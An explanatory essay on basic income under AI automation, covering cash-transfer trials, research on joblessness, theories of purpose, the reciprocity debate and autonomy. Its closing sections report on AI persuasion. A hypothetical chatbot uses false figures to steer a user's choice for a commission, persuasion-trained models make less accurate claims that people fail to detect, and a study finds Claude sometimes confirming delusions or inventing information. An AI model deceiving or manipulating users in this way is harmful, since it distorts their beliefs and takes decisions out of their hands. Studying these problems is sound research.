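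Philip Trammell doubts that this will keep many people in work. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*), he imagined a Mongolian economist of 1400 trying to predict how people would spend far greater wealth. People want only so many horses and so much yogurt, so the economist might have expected them to spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, inventors created cars, films and air conditioning, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects AI to speed up the invention of new things to buy.

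Imas replies that rich people devote a larger share of their spending to restaurants, education and entertainment than poor people do, but this shows only what rich people choose from the products available today. The experiments don't settle the matter either, because a taste for handmade prints is weak evidence of how much people will spend on products that nobody has invented yet. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may shrink and that economists lack the data to forecast demand for human services.

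Even if Trammell is right about jobs, some human attention would still be scarce. A basic income can't buy everyone an hour with the same famous teacher, or something people want because others don't have it. Ordinary attention would be easier to find, because few people would need a job and they would have many more free hours for friendship, coaching and care.

### Why GDP is a poor measure of choice

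GDP can understate gains when prices collapse. Suppose a tenant used to pay a lawyer $200 to check a lease and now gets equally good advice from a free chatbot. She has the advice and another $200 to spend. But if statisticians don't treat the chatbot as the same service at a lower price, they will record a fall in the output of legal advice. They also weight each product by how much people spend on it, so once something is almost free, people could use a hundred times as much of it and hardly change measured growth.

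GDP can also overstate gains when people spend money to outdo each other. If two families each pay tutors $50,000 to win the last place at a university, GDP rises by $100,000, but only one child gets the place, just as one would have without any tutors. The children may learn something, but it may not be worth $100,000 to them. Hirsch argued in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* that as the desire to outdo others becomes a more important motive, extra output does less and less to give people what they want.

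The two errors won't reliably cancel out, and neither shows what a person with only a basic income can do. It would be more useful to track whether that person can rent a decent home, see a doctor, pay for some help in old age and move to another town. The investor Albert Wenger, on the blog Continuations, distinguishes sufficiency, when a society can meet everyone's needs, from abundance, when it can also meet their wants. Sufficiency is much easier to reach, and it may be enough for most of the freedom that a basic income is meant to provide.

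### Energy, materials and ecological limits

Post-growth economists also want to aim for enough, partly because they think the planet can't support endless growth. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that explosive growth from AI could be catastrophic for the environment. Economic activity is still closely tied to energy and material use, and humanity has already crossed seven of the nine "planetary boundaries", which are estimated safe limits for climate change, species loss and other environmental changes. They add that once people have what they need, more income does little for their wellbeing.

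The size of the problem depends on two numbers:

environmental damage = output × damage per dollar of output

If output grows by 2 percent a year, damage per dollar of output has to fall by about 2 percent a year to keep total damage steady. If output grows by 15 percent, damage per dollar has to fall by 13 percent. Better technology can lower the damage per dollar, but it can also raise demand. If engineers halve the electricity that an AI task needs and people then run three times as many tasks, total use rises by half. O'Neill and colleagues expect this rebound effect to outweigh most gains in efficiency.

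The best reply is that an economy that used five times as much electricity, all from solar and wind, could emit far less carbon than today's. O'Neill and colleagues agree that renewables are already cheaper than fossil fuels, and blame politics and vested interests for the slow switch, which weakens their case that growth itself is the obstacle, at least for the climate. Clean power does less to limit mining and the use of farmland and water. Growth in care, teaching or software uses fewer materials than growth in cars and large houses, so the damage also depends on what people buy with their new income.

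The post-growth argument is a stronger objection to tenfold growth in rich countries than to a basic income. The United States could already afford a basic income without further growth. But world output is far too small to give everyone a comparable one, so people in poor countries need growth much more than Americans do.

O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on the use of energy and materials, including limits on data centres' energy use. Governments could adopt a cap without first settling whether output can grow without more energy and materials. If it can't, the cap will slow growth, but if engineers find cleaner methods, output can keep rising. The cap would make energy scarce in the same way as land and raise its price. Poor households would suffer most unless the government sold energy permits and shared the revenue. Data centres and factories might also move abroad if a country acted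 alone.

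## What do people do when they no longer need to work for a living?

No society has given everyone enough money to live on without working, so nobody knows how most people would spend their time. Researchers have studied people who receive extra cash for a few years and can still work if they like, and people who lose their jobs and much of their income. AI could create a third situation, in which people have a secure income but no employer needs them.

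### Two trials that paid people for three years

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2025) reports on a study of cash payments that Sam Altman helped to fund. The study gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 randomly chosen people in Illinois and Texas, and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000 similar people. Participants' households had an average income of about $29,900 in 2019. The paper combines surveys with employers' records and diaries that people kept on their phones.

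In Germany, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("my basic income") recruited 107 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone on below-average incomes, and paid them €1,200 a month for three years. More than two million people had applied. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened to the recipients' work, and *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) covers their wellbeing.

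| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 2,000 people | 1,580 people |
| Rise in household income | About 40% | 46% to 110% |
| Share of people with a job | Down 3.9 percentage points | No change, give or take 5 points |
| Hours worked per week | Down 1 to 2 | Down about 1.3 |
| Mental health | Better in the first year only | Better by 0.31 standard deviations |
| Life satisfaction | Better in the first year only | Better by 0.43 standard deviations |

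A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. An improvement of 0.31 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to a score higher than about 62 percent of it.

The German and American findings on work are similar. Hours fell by roughly the same amount in both countries. Employment fell in the American study but didn't change in the German one. With only 107 recipients, however, Bernhard and colleagues can rule out only changes of more than 5 percentage points in Germany, so they could have missed a fall as large as the American one. Few people gave up work in either country. Both the German public and academic experts had expected a much larger effect, according to WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026).

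#### What the Americans did

For each dollar they received, the American recipients earned about 16 cents less. Their partners also worked less, so household earnings fell by about 29 cents. Most of the drop came from people having no job rather than working shorter weeks. The average spell without a job lasted 7.8 months in the comparison group and 0.8 months longer among recipients.

Advocates of basic income often hope that people will use this extra time to find better work. In *Unconditional Cash Study*, a summary by OpenResearch, which ran the research, a recipient named Jessie said the money made it possible to "hold out and try and find the right fit". But Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients did not get better jobs on average, based on questions about pay, promotion, discrimination, irregular shifts and much else. They can rule out an average pay rise of more than 60 cents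 an hour.

Recipients gained 1.4 hours a week and spent the largest part of it on leisure. They did not spend more time on childcare, exercise or self-improvement, but the gain was only 12 minutes a day, which is too little to transform anyone's life. Parents reported supervising their children better, though the children's schoolwork and behaviour did not measurably improve.

The money had more effect on where people lived. Over the three years, 43 percent of the comparison group moved, and recipients were 4.1 percentage points more likely to do so. Recipients were also 1.9 points more likely to move to a different local job market, which 12 percent of the comparison group did. A move can be worth a lot to someone even if it doesn't lead to a better job.

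Recipients' plans for study and business changed more than what they did. They became more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks, but they were not significantly more likely to start one. OpenResearch reports that they were 14 percent more likely to say they had pursued education or training in the final year, but college records show no significant rise in degrees. People in their twenties may have studied more, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

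*Does Income Affect Health* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients went to hospitals and dentists more often, but their physical health did not measurably improve. Stress fell and food security rose a lot at first, but these gains soon faded, so a one-year trial would have looked like a clear success for mental health.

#### Why the Germans felt better for longer

Eighteen months after the last payment, 96 percent of the improvement in the German recipients' overall wellbeing remained, even though their satisfaction with their income had fallen back to about the comparison group's level. Recipients had spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends, slept at least an hour longer a week, saved about a third of the money and given away 7 to 8 percent of it. They also felt more in control of their lives.

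Bohmann and colleagues attribute the difference partly to household size. Each German recipient lived alone at the start and could decide how to spend the whole €1,200, whereas the American payment went to households with an average of three members. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net, so recipients there may have been freer to spend the money on things other than emergencies. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

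The German sample is small, and participants chosen over two million other applicants may feel grateful to the researchers. But gratitude doesn't explain well why the gains lasted long after the money stopped. Bohmann and colleagues also checked whether disappointment in the comparison group could explain the result and think it unlikely. The trial is good evidence that cash can improve the lives of single people who already have work, but much weaker evidence that it would do the same for everyone.

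### What the smaller pilots add

American cities and charities have run many other trials, and the two sides of the debate interpret them differently. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment. The organisation campaigns for guaranteed income and has funded some of the pilots. Its review includes studies without random assignment and participants' own accounts.

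*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counted 122 pilots, of which 30 assigned people at random and reported employment. Employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across those 30, but fell by an average of 3.2 points in the four that paid at least 500 people. Half of the 30 paid 151 people or fewer, and the typical pilot lost track of more than a third of its participants. The comparison between the paid and control groups would be misleading if people who found jobs were more likely to keep answering surveys in one group than in the other.

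The larger trials deserve more weight, and they suggest that a modest payment leads to a modest fall in work. Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, warn that even the best pilots took place during or soon after the pandemic and may not predict the effects of a permanent national scheme.

### Payments that last longer

Someone who gives up a good job because of payments that last only three years may struggle to get the job back, so a permanent income could have a larger effect on whether people work.

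The longest trial is in Kenya, where GiveDirectly promised every adult in some villages about $22.50 a month for 12 years. According to Central Florida Public Media's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023), researchers compared about 5,000 recipients with nearly 12,000 other people. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, report the results of the first two years. Households worked as many hours as before, but they did less paid farm work and spent more time on businesses of their own. The number of businesses outside farming rose by 25 percent, and those businesses' revenue after costs nearly doubled. Reports of depression fell substantially. (Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.)

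Other villages received the same monthly payments for only two years. By the time of the survey, people in both groups had received about the same amount, so any differences probably came from what they expected to receive later. People with ten more years of payments ahead did not work less than the others, and their villages seem to have gained more businesses, though that difference could be due to chance. This is encouraging evidence about long-term payments, but $22.50 a month is too little to retire on. Many villagers also lacked the money to start a business, which is a less common obstacle in rich countries.

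Alaska's dividend has lasted much longer, though it was worth only about $1,600 per person in 2019. Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before the dividend began. They found no effect on total employment and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. They suggest that dividend spending in local shops created jobs, which made up for any tendency to work less. A trial that pays a thousand people scattered across two states can't detect an effect like that.

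The casino payments of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians are larger and also have no end date. Akee and colleagues (2010) studied these families and found that parents did not work less. Children from the poorest households had about one more year of schooling by age 21.

#### Lottery winners

Some lottery winners receive enough to stop working for good. Economists compare people who won different amounts, or who won at different times, because luck determines who gets how much.

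Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) surveyed Massachusetts lottery winners who were paid in yearly instalments and found that they earned about 11 cents less for each extra dollar they received a year. Golosov and colleagues used American tax records and found a much larger drop of about 50 cents, with richer households cutting back more than poorer ones. Swedish winners studied by Cesarini and colleagues (2017) also reduced their earnings modestly and for many years. At the two American rates, a yearly payment of $18,000 would reduce yearly earnings by about $2,000 to $9,000.

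The higher figure would be a serious problem for a basic income that relied on taxing wages. It would matter much less if machines produced nearly everything, because output would hardly fall when people worked less. The effect on people's wellbeing would then matter more than the effect on how many hours they work.

Large lottery wins seem to improve people's lives. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who won large prizes remained more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, though the effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were much smaller. But people who play the lottery may not be typical, and winners who stop working become richer than most of their neighbours, an advantage that a universal payment would not give anyone.

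### When other people keep working

The American trial paid less than the poverty line for someone living alone. The German trial paid close to the poverty line, but recipients knew when the payments would end. Both trials probably understate how many people would stop working if they had a comfortable income for life.

Recipients also lived among people who still had jobs. Someone who takes a Tuesday off has few friends to spend it with, and people at parties still ask what she does. If millions of people stopped working at once, they would have more company during the day, and towns might open more clubs and workshops. Not working would also become more respectable. Life without a job could therefore be more attractive than any trial suggests, and work could fall much further.

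A larger limitation is that every recipient could still look for a job. German recipients reported that just being able to leave improved how they felt about their work, according to WU Vienna. Denise, the bookkeeper whose job went to AI, would have the income but not the choice to stay or leave. Bohmann and colleagues think recipients probably benefited from staying in work, so the German results can't show how people would feel if nobody wanted to hire them.

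### What people lose when they lose a job

In 1933, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published the classic study of joblessness. It describes Marienthal, an Austrian village where the textile factory closed around 1930 and most families lost their only wage. Villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Library loans fell by about half, even though the library had stopped charging. Men walked slowly, stood about in the street and struggled to recall how they had spent the day. Women still had meals to cook and children to look after, and the researchers remarked that these women were unpaid but not really unemployed.

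Critics of a society without work often cite Marienthal, where the villagers were desperately poor as well as unemployed. The researchers sorted families by how well they were coping. Those coping best had incomes of about 34 schillings a month per adult, while the most apathetic had about 19. Lack of money was clearly part of the trouble, but because everyone became poor and idle at the same time, the study can't show how much of the damage a basic income would have prevented.

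Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. Researchers since then have tried to separate the effects of these from the effect of pay.

#### Income

Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998) followed German men over several years and found that those who lost their jobs became much less satisfied with their lives. The drop in income explained only a small part of the decline.

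Hussam and colleagues (2022) tested the question more directly in refugee camps in Bangladesh. They randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to receive paid work, a weekly payment of equal value without work, or neither. Work improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than the cash did, and 66 percent of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay. The results suggest that people who have nothing else to do need more than money. But they probably exaggerate how much a person with friends, hobbies and freedom of movement would miss a job, because refugees in the camps have very few other ways to fill the day.

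#### Status

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) studied Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. Their days hardly changed, and they didn't become richer, but they became markedly more satisfied with their lives. The most likely reason is that society expects an unemployed person, but not a pensioner, to be looking for work. Clark (2003) found something similar in Britain, where unemployed people were less unhappy if many others around them were also out of work.

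This evidence is hopeful because a society can change what it expects of people. If hardly anyone needed a job, not having one would not be shameful. But a change in expectations may not be enough. In Marienthal, almost everyone was out of work, and the village still became apathetic.

#### Structure and company

Knabe and colleagues (2010) asked Germans to describe the previous day hour by hour. Over the whole day, unemployed people felt about as good as people with jobs, although they were far less satisfied with their lives. People with jobs enjoyed each kind of activity more, but they spent much of the day working, which they enjoyed less than most other things.

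Retirement is the closest thing in today's rich countries to a secure income without a job. Lower-income workers report more purpose in life after they retire, according to research that the economist Betsey Stevenson cites in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*. But Rohwedder and Willis (2010) compared rich countries with different pension rules and found that early retirement seemed to weaken people's memory. Pensioners have also had decades to make friends and discover what they like doing, often through work. An eighteen-year-old who expects never to have a job would have to do both in some other way.

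A basic income could replace lost wages immediately, and the stigma of having no job might fade over time. Company and a reason to get up in the morning would be harder to replace. People might find them in choirs, sports teams, churches, volunteering or family life, but Americans have already been doing fewer of these things together. Stevenson reports that the average time they spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 minutes in 2020, and that most of the decline came before the pandemic.

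### Does a life without needed work lack purpose?

Higher income reliably makes people more satisfied with their lives, though each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Stevenson finds no such pattern for purpose. In surveys from 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning, largely because they were more religious. In Japan, people who volunteered and took part in their communities reported more *ikigai*, a word for what makes life worth living, while income was only weakly linked to it. Growth from AI could therefore make people more satisfied without giving them a greater sense of purpose.

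Stevenson's best historical comparison is the American housewife. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners removed much of the hardest work at home, but at first families responded by expecting cleaner houses and more elaborate meals. Mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965. Many felt busy but not needed, which the writer Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name" in 1963. Friedan wanted women to keep the machines and find new roles in education, public life, creative work and paid jobs. Millions of women went on to take paid jobs. People who lost their work to AI could follow much of Friedan's advice, but paid jobs might no longer exist.

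#### Bostrom's "solved world"

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world", in which technology can do almost anything people want and society has dealt with its worst problems. He distinguishes two degrees of human redundancy. In shallow redundancy, nobody needs to work for money, but people still have to exercise to get fit and practise to learn the piano. In deep redundancy, machines could give people fitness and skills without any effort on their part, and could perhaps bring up children better than their parents do.

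In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares everyday necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft body in shape. People have always had to do things to get what they want, and this has given their lives structure. If a machine could always get the result faster and better, people might see no point in doing anything themselves.

If AGI paid for a basic income, people would no longer need to work for a living, but they would still have reasons to do other things themselves. Someone who wanted to run a marathon would still have to train, and her sister would still want her company rather than a machine's. Making even these things unnecessary would take technology far beyond what a basic income requires, so that possibility is a weak reason to oppose one.

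Bostrom is optimistic even about the extreme case. People could enjoy much greater pleasure than they do now, spend time on beauty and understanding, and invent goals for themselves, as golfers do. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole herself, with a club, so having a machine do it for her would spoil the game.

Some purposes would come from other people. If Maricel wants Denise to write the speech for her wedding, Denise has a reason to write it herself, however good an AI's speech might be. Traditions work the same way, because a family whose robots cooked the holiday meal and sang the songs would not have kept up its tradition. Bostrom also thinks people might notice "quiet values" that more urgent problems now overshadow, such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape.

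Relationships are the most convincing of these answers, but AI could weaken them too. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, mentions a friend who still prefers to discuss her problems with him but knows people who would rather talk to an AI. If AI companions became more patient and charming than human friends, people might stop needing each other's company. Bostrom isn't sure this would be bad and suspects that people dislike the idea partly because of their upbringing. But someone who finds purpose in being a good friend would lose that purpose if her friends no longer needed her.

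#### Danaher's utopia of games

John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, is much more hostile to paid work. *Automation and Utopia* (2019) argues that most jobs are bad for the people who do them, because they give employers too much power over workers and take over too much of workers' lives. Danaher therefore wants to automate paid work. He worries more about automation in the rest of life, where people could become passive recipients of benefits they didn't help produce and don't understand.

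Danaher compares two ways to avoid this. One is for people to merge with technology, using implants and other enhancements to keep up with machines. He finds this less attractive, partly because it could prolong the competition for jobs. He prefers the other, which he calls a virtual utopia, where people give up trying to be useful and devote themselves to games, crafts and other pursuits with low stakes. The word "virtual" is a little misleading, since a chess club or a pottery class would count as much as a computer simulation.

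His model is *The Grasshopper* (1978) by the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". On this view, the value of a game lies in playing it well. Players can develop skill, courage and friendship even though nothing outside the game depends on the result. Chess is good evidence for this, since a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and millions of people still play and study the game because they want to play it themselves.

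Suits also raised a powerful objection near the end of his book, where the Grasshopper has a vision of people in utopia who come to feel that their lives are worthless if they are only playing games. They persuade themselves that they are doing real work again. Many people today want to be useful as well as skilful. A retired nurse may enjoy chess and still miss knowing she had helped a patient.

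Danaher could reply that being useful is valuable mainly because the world is full of suffering, and that a nurse should be glad if nobody needs nursing. That argument is persuasive about disease but less so about being needed at all. Even with abundance, people would have more to do than play games. Children would still want their parents' attention, and lonely neighbours would still want visitors. Citizens would also have to keep watch over the governments and companies that controlled their income, because it would be risky to leave that job to machines.

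Stevenson expects the loss of purpose to be a particular danger for people in intellectual jobs, who are the most likely to find meaning in their work. Philosophers and economists belong to that group, so they may overestimate how much people in other jobs, such as warehouse workers, would miss working.

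## When is a person's choice of how to live a free one?

Denise, the bookkeeper who lost her job to AI, would like to retrain as a carpenter. She has the formal freedom to do so if no law or other person stops her, even if she has no money. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), Philippe Van Parijs uses "real freedom" to mean having the means as well as the legal right. Denise lacks the real freedom to retrain if she can't pay the $8,000 course fee. A basic income of $18,000 would give her that freedom.

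She could still end up with a life she didn't choose. Suppose she asks a chatbot about the course, and the company behind it earns a commission from a rival course in office software. The chatbot uses false figures to convince her that carpenters will soon be out of work, so she signs up for the software course. She had the right to train as a carpenter and the money to do it, but she lacked autonomy, which means directing one's own life by choosing among adequate options without being coerced or manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, which concerns whether people can act on their desires, from autonomy, which concerns whether those desires are really their own.

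In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an autonomous person needs the mental abilities to make plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. The chatbot took away Denise's independence. To show why options matter, Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit for the rest of his life. He has enough to eat, but he can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later. An adequate range doesn't have to include every option. If nobody near Denise teaches carpentry, she lacks the real freedom to learn it, but she can still be autonomous if she has other things worth doing.

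### Why equal payments give unequal freedom

Suppose Denise's neighbour Paul uses a wheelchair and also receives $18,000 a year. If he has to spend $7,000 of it on a lift, an adapted van and help at home, he has $11,000 left for everything else, while Denise has the full $18,000. In *Equality of What?* (1979), the economist Amartya Sen used a similar case to argue that people with equal resources may not be equally able to live well. He wanted societies to equalise "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, eat properly and take part in community life.

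Sen tested other measures of equality on the same kind of case. A government that wanted the greatest total happiness might give Paul less than Denise, if each dollar did less for his happiness than for hers. A government that followed John Rawls would compare their rights and incomes, find them equal and give Paul nothing extra. A government that wanted everyone to be equally happy would help Paul if he were miserable, but not if he were cheerful by nature or expected little from life, even if he couldn't leave his flat.

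In *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?*, Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2019) would deal with part of this problem by providing some of the basic income as services. To decide how much, they ask what share people would want as free health care and education if they didn't know their own health or talents. They admit that this gives only rough guidelines, and they would keep targeted help for people in crisis. Paul's case is a good reason not to fund a basic income by cutting disability benefits.

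### Van Parijs's case for an unconditional income

Van Parijs argues that justice requires paying people whether or not they work. The argument has five premises:

1. A just society gives as much real freedom as possible to those who have the least, without favouring any one way of life.
2. People are responsible for their own tastes, so society should compare people's means instead of how satisfied they are.
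3. Everyone has an equal claim to wealth that people receive without earning it, such as land and inheritances.
4. People may trade their equal shares, so anyone who uses more than one share should pay the others for it.
5. Good jobs are scarce too, and part of the pay is a reward for having the job, not for doing the work. Everyone has an equal claim to that part as well.

Van Parijs concludes that the government should pay everyone the highest income it can sustain.

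His essay *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991) explains the argument with two equally talented people called Crazy and Lazy. Crazy wants a high income and works hard for it, while Lazy prefers free time. High taxes make Crazy miserable, but under the second premise nobody has to compensate her for that, just as nobody has to buy champagne for someone who can't enjoy beer. If each of them starts with a plot of land worth $10,000 a year in rent and Crazy farms both, she owes $20,000, which is split equally between them. Lazy gets $10,000 without working because Crazy is using his plot.

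Land and inheritances alone would not pay for much. Van Parijs estimated that bequests and gifts came to 10 to 15 percent of national income in rich countries, and expected people to save less if the state took them all. He therefore needs the fifth premise. If a job pays $60,000 and an equally skilled unemployed person would do it for $45,000, the other $15,000 is a kind of economic rent. Employers may pay it because replacing staff is expensive or because well-paid staff work harder. Nobody can measure this rent job by job, so Van Parijs would tax wages.

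The philosopher Gijs van Donselaar objects to the fourth premise. Suppose there are four plots, and Lazy wants to farm one and Crazy three. If each gets two, Lazy can charge Crazy for a plot he never meant to use. Van Donselaar calls this parasitic, because Lazy gains from having Crazy around and Crazy loses from having Lazy around. Van Parijs could answer that wanting to farm a third plot doesn't give Crazy a right to have it for free.

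Van Donselaar also points out that if there were more land than anyone wanted, a share of it would be worth nothing, and this part of the argument would justify no payment. The size of the income depends on the value of scarce things, which may be more or less than people need. Widerquist (2011), in *Why we demand an unconditional basic income*, supports the policy but thinks Van Parijs's argument fails to explain why the income must cover basic needs.

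### The reciprocity objection

Many people think that anyone who takes from society should give something back. In 1971, when Hawaii made newcomers wait a year for welfare, a state senator said, "There must be no parasites in paradise." Rawls took a similar view in 1988, writing that people who surf all day off Malibu "must find a way to support themselves". He suggested counting leisure as part of a person's fair share, so someone who could work but prefers to surf would already have received that share as free time.

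In *Liberal Equality, Exploitation, and the Case for an Unconditional Basic Income* (1997), the political theorist Stuart White argues that a substantial basic income would let people who choose not to work exploit those who do. According to the Citizen's Income Trust's review of his book *The Civic Minimum* (2003), White's principle of fair reciprocity is that people who enjoy a generous minimum share of what society produces owe society a contribution in return. He would ask less of people whose disabilities limit what they can do. White accepts that everyone may have an equal share of the value of land, since nobody made it. But wages come from people working together now, so he would share the rent in them only with people who are willing to contribute.

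Van Parijs replies that surfers don't live off other people's labour if they receive only their share of wealth that today's workers didn't create. He says people with attractive jobs, including himself and most of his readers, are the ones who take too much. Surfers who wanted expensive boards or a mansion in Malibu would still have to work to pay for them.

Van Parijs and Vanderborght add that most income in rich countries is a gift from earlier generations, who built and invented what makes today's workers productive. They accept that reciprocity should govern joint projects, such as cooking the family meal or organising a street party, but think everyone should start with an equal share of this inheritance. They concede that producing goods for the market might also be a joint project. If it is, White has a good case for attaching conditions to the part of a basic income that comes from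 wages.

Van Parijs also wants society to encourage a strong work ethic alongside the unconditional income, according to BIEN's *Should surfers be ostracized?*. Such an ethic might keep enough people working to fund the payments, but a surfer whose neighbours despised him would suffer for his way of life.

### If machines do the work

White's own argument includes an exception that matters for AI. White imagines five people who arrive on a desert island and find machines that an earlier generation left behind. Each person can take an equal share of the machines' value without exploiting anyone, because no living person made the machines. White thought such wealth was too small to fund a substantial income, but it could be large enough if machines produced nearly everything.

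The exception wouldn't apply immediately, because living engineers and investors will have built the first of these machines. They could object that a surfer who receives a dividend from their data centres is taking what they made. This objection would weaken as the builders died and machines built more machines. It is also weaker to the extent that the builders relied on public research and other people's writing.

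Automation would also change which of Van Parijs's premises his argument depends on most. With few jobs left, there would be little rent in wages to share but far more wealth in land and machines, so the premise about jobs, which White disputes most, would hardly matter. Van Parijs and Vanderborght say that their case doesn't depend on robots taking people's jobs.

It also makes little sense to demand work from Denise if nobody has a use for it, since invented tasks would benefit no one. Some work would probably still need people, such as sitting on juries or keeping company with the dying. If Denise took her turn and the surfer refused his, she would have a fair complaint. Society could pay extra for this work, or require a few days of it each year from everyone who is able.

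Lister (2020), in *Reconsidering the reciprocity objection to unconditional basic income*, argues that the objection works only if reciprocity limits what people owe each other. On this view, people have to share only with those who are willing to contribute. Denise would qualify because she would work if anyone needed her, but a surfer who would refuse even then might not. This version of the objection could still hold when human labour is no longer needed, but it would be hard to apply because officials can't test people's willingness to do jobs that don't exist.

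Once machines do most of the work, the exploitation objection would justify at most a light duty to help. It is much stronger during the transition, when nurses and builders might still work full time while others lived on a basic income. White later became more sympathetic to an unconditional income, even without full automation. In *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income*, he concluded that three replies, including one about inherited assets, together form a powerful answer to the objection, though there might be other reasons of justice for setting conditions.

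### When people's wants are not their own

A basic income does less for people who have learned not to want much. A girl who grows up where nobody goes to university may decide early that it isn't for her, and a payment at 18 won't necessarily change her mind. Sen's cheerful disabled person may likewise have lowered his hopes to fit what he could have. Van Parijs's second premise makes people responsible for their tastes, which seems fair for someone who comes to like champagne but much less fair for someone who has learned to expect little because of poverty or prejudice.

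Rapid change can also take options away from people who already know what they want. Someone who has spent twenty years becoming a good translator can't easily replace that work with a new vocation, even if a basic income fully covers the lost wages. Wall argues in *Autonomy and options* that autonomy depends partly on stable surroundings, which markets and new technology often disrupt.

Addictive products affect people who know what they want but can't stick to it. A gambler may decide every morning to stop but bet again that evening. Nobody forces him, and he has the money to do other things. A monthly payment might make matters worse by giving him more to lose. AI could make such products harder to resist by helping companies find out what keeps each customer playing.

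### How well can AI change people's minds?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked 76,977 British adults to chat with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political questions. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the typical setup, people moved 9.4 points further towards the AI's side than a comparison group did. The most persuasive combination of methods moved them an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. In a follow-up one month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

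Tailoring an AI's arguments to each person, which many people fear, added less than half a point to their persuasive effect. Training after a model's basic development raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and telling models to pack in facts and evidence raised it by 27 percent. The same methods made the models less accurate. When one GPT-4o model was told to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent otherwise. Telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, so lies didn't cause the gains. Special training also made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger one, so safeguards at the biggest AI companies won't stop everyone who wants to misuse AI to persuade people.

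*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and could earn cash bonuses for persuading people.

| Who did the persuading | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
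| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI writing at human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims in the same conversation, about 37 compared with 12 when it had to write like a person. When participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus, AI also raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21 pence, three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

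These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and four and a half months after the donation study, the conversations had no detectable effect on a new decision to give. The participants had volunteered for paid studies, and most of the questions were about public policy. People may be harder to sway about their own lives, which they know more about. But someone who consults an assistant every day gives it far more chances to sway them than a single conversation does.

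A chatbot can change Denise's mind without manipulating her, for example by giving her true and relevant facts about carpentry that help her make a better choice. But participants in the 2026 experiments were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making false claims, and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This is a serious problem for autonomy, because people can't correct for bad information they don't notice.

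### What happens in ordinary conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to grade 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week of December 2025. *Who's in Charge?*, their Anthropic-led study, looked for signs that the chatbot might leave someone with false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with its own, or take over decisions that depend on their values.

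Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made up information, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

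A few users seemed unable to stop asking Claude what to do. They asked before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first, and kept coming back after saying they would act on their own. Among conversations with moderate or severe signs of dependence, about a quarter involved people who had no working support from family, friends or professionals.

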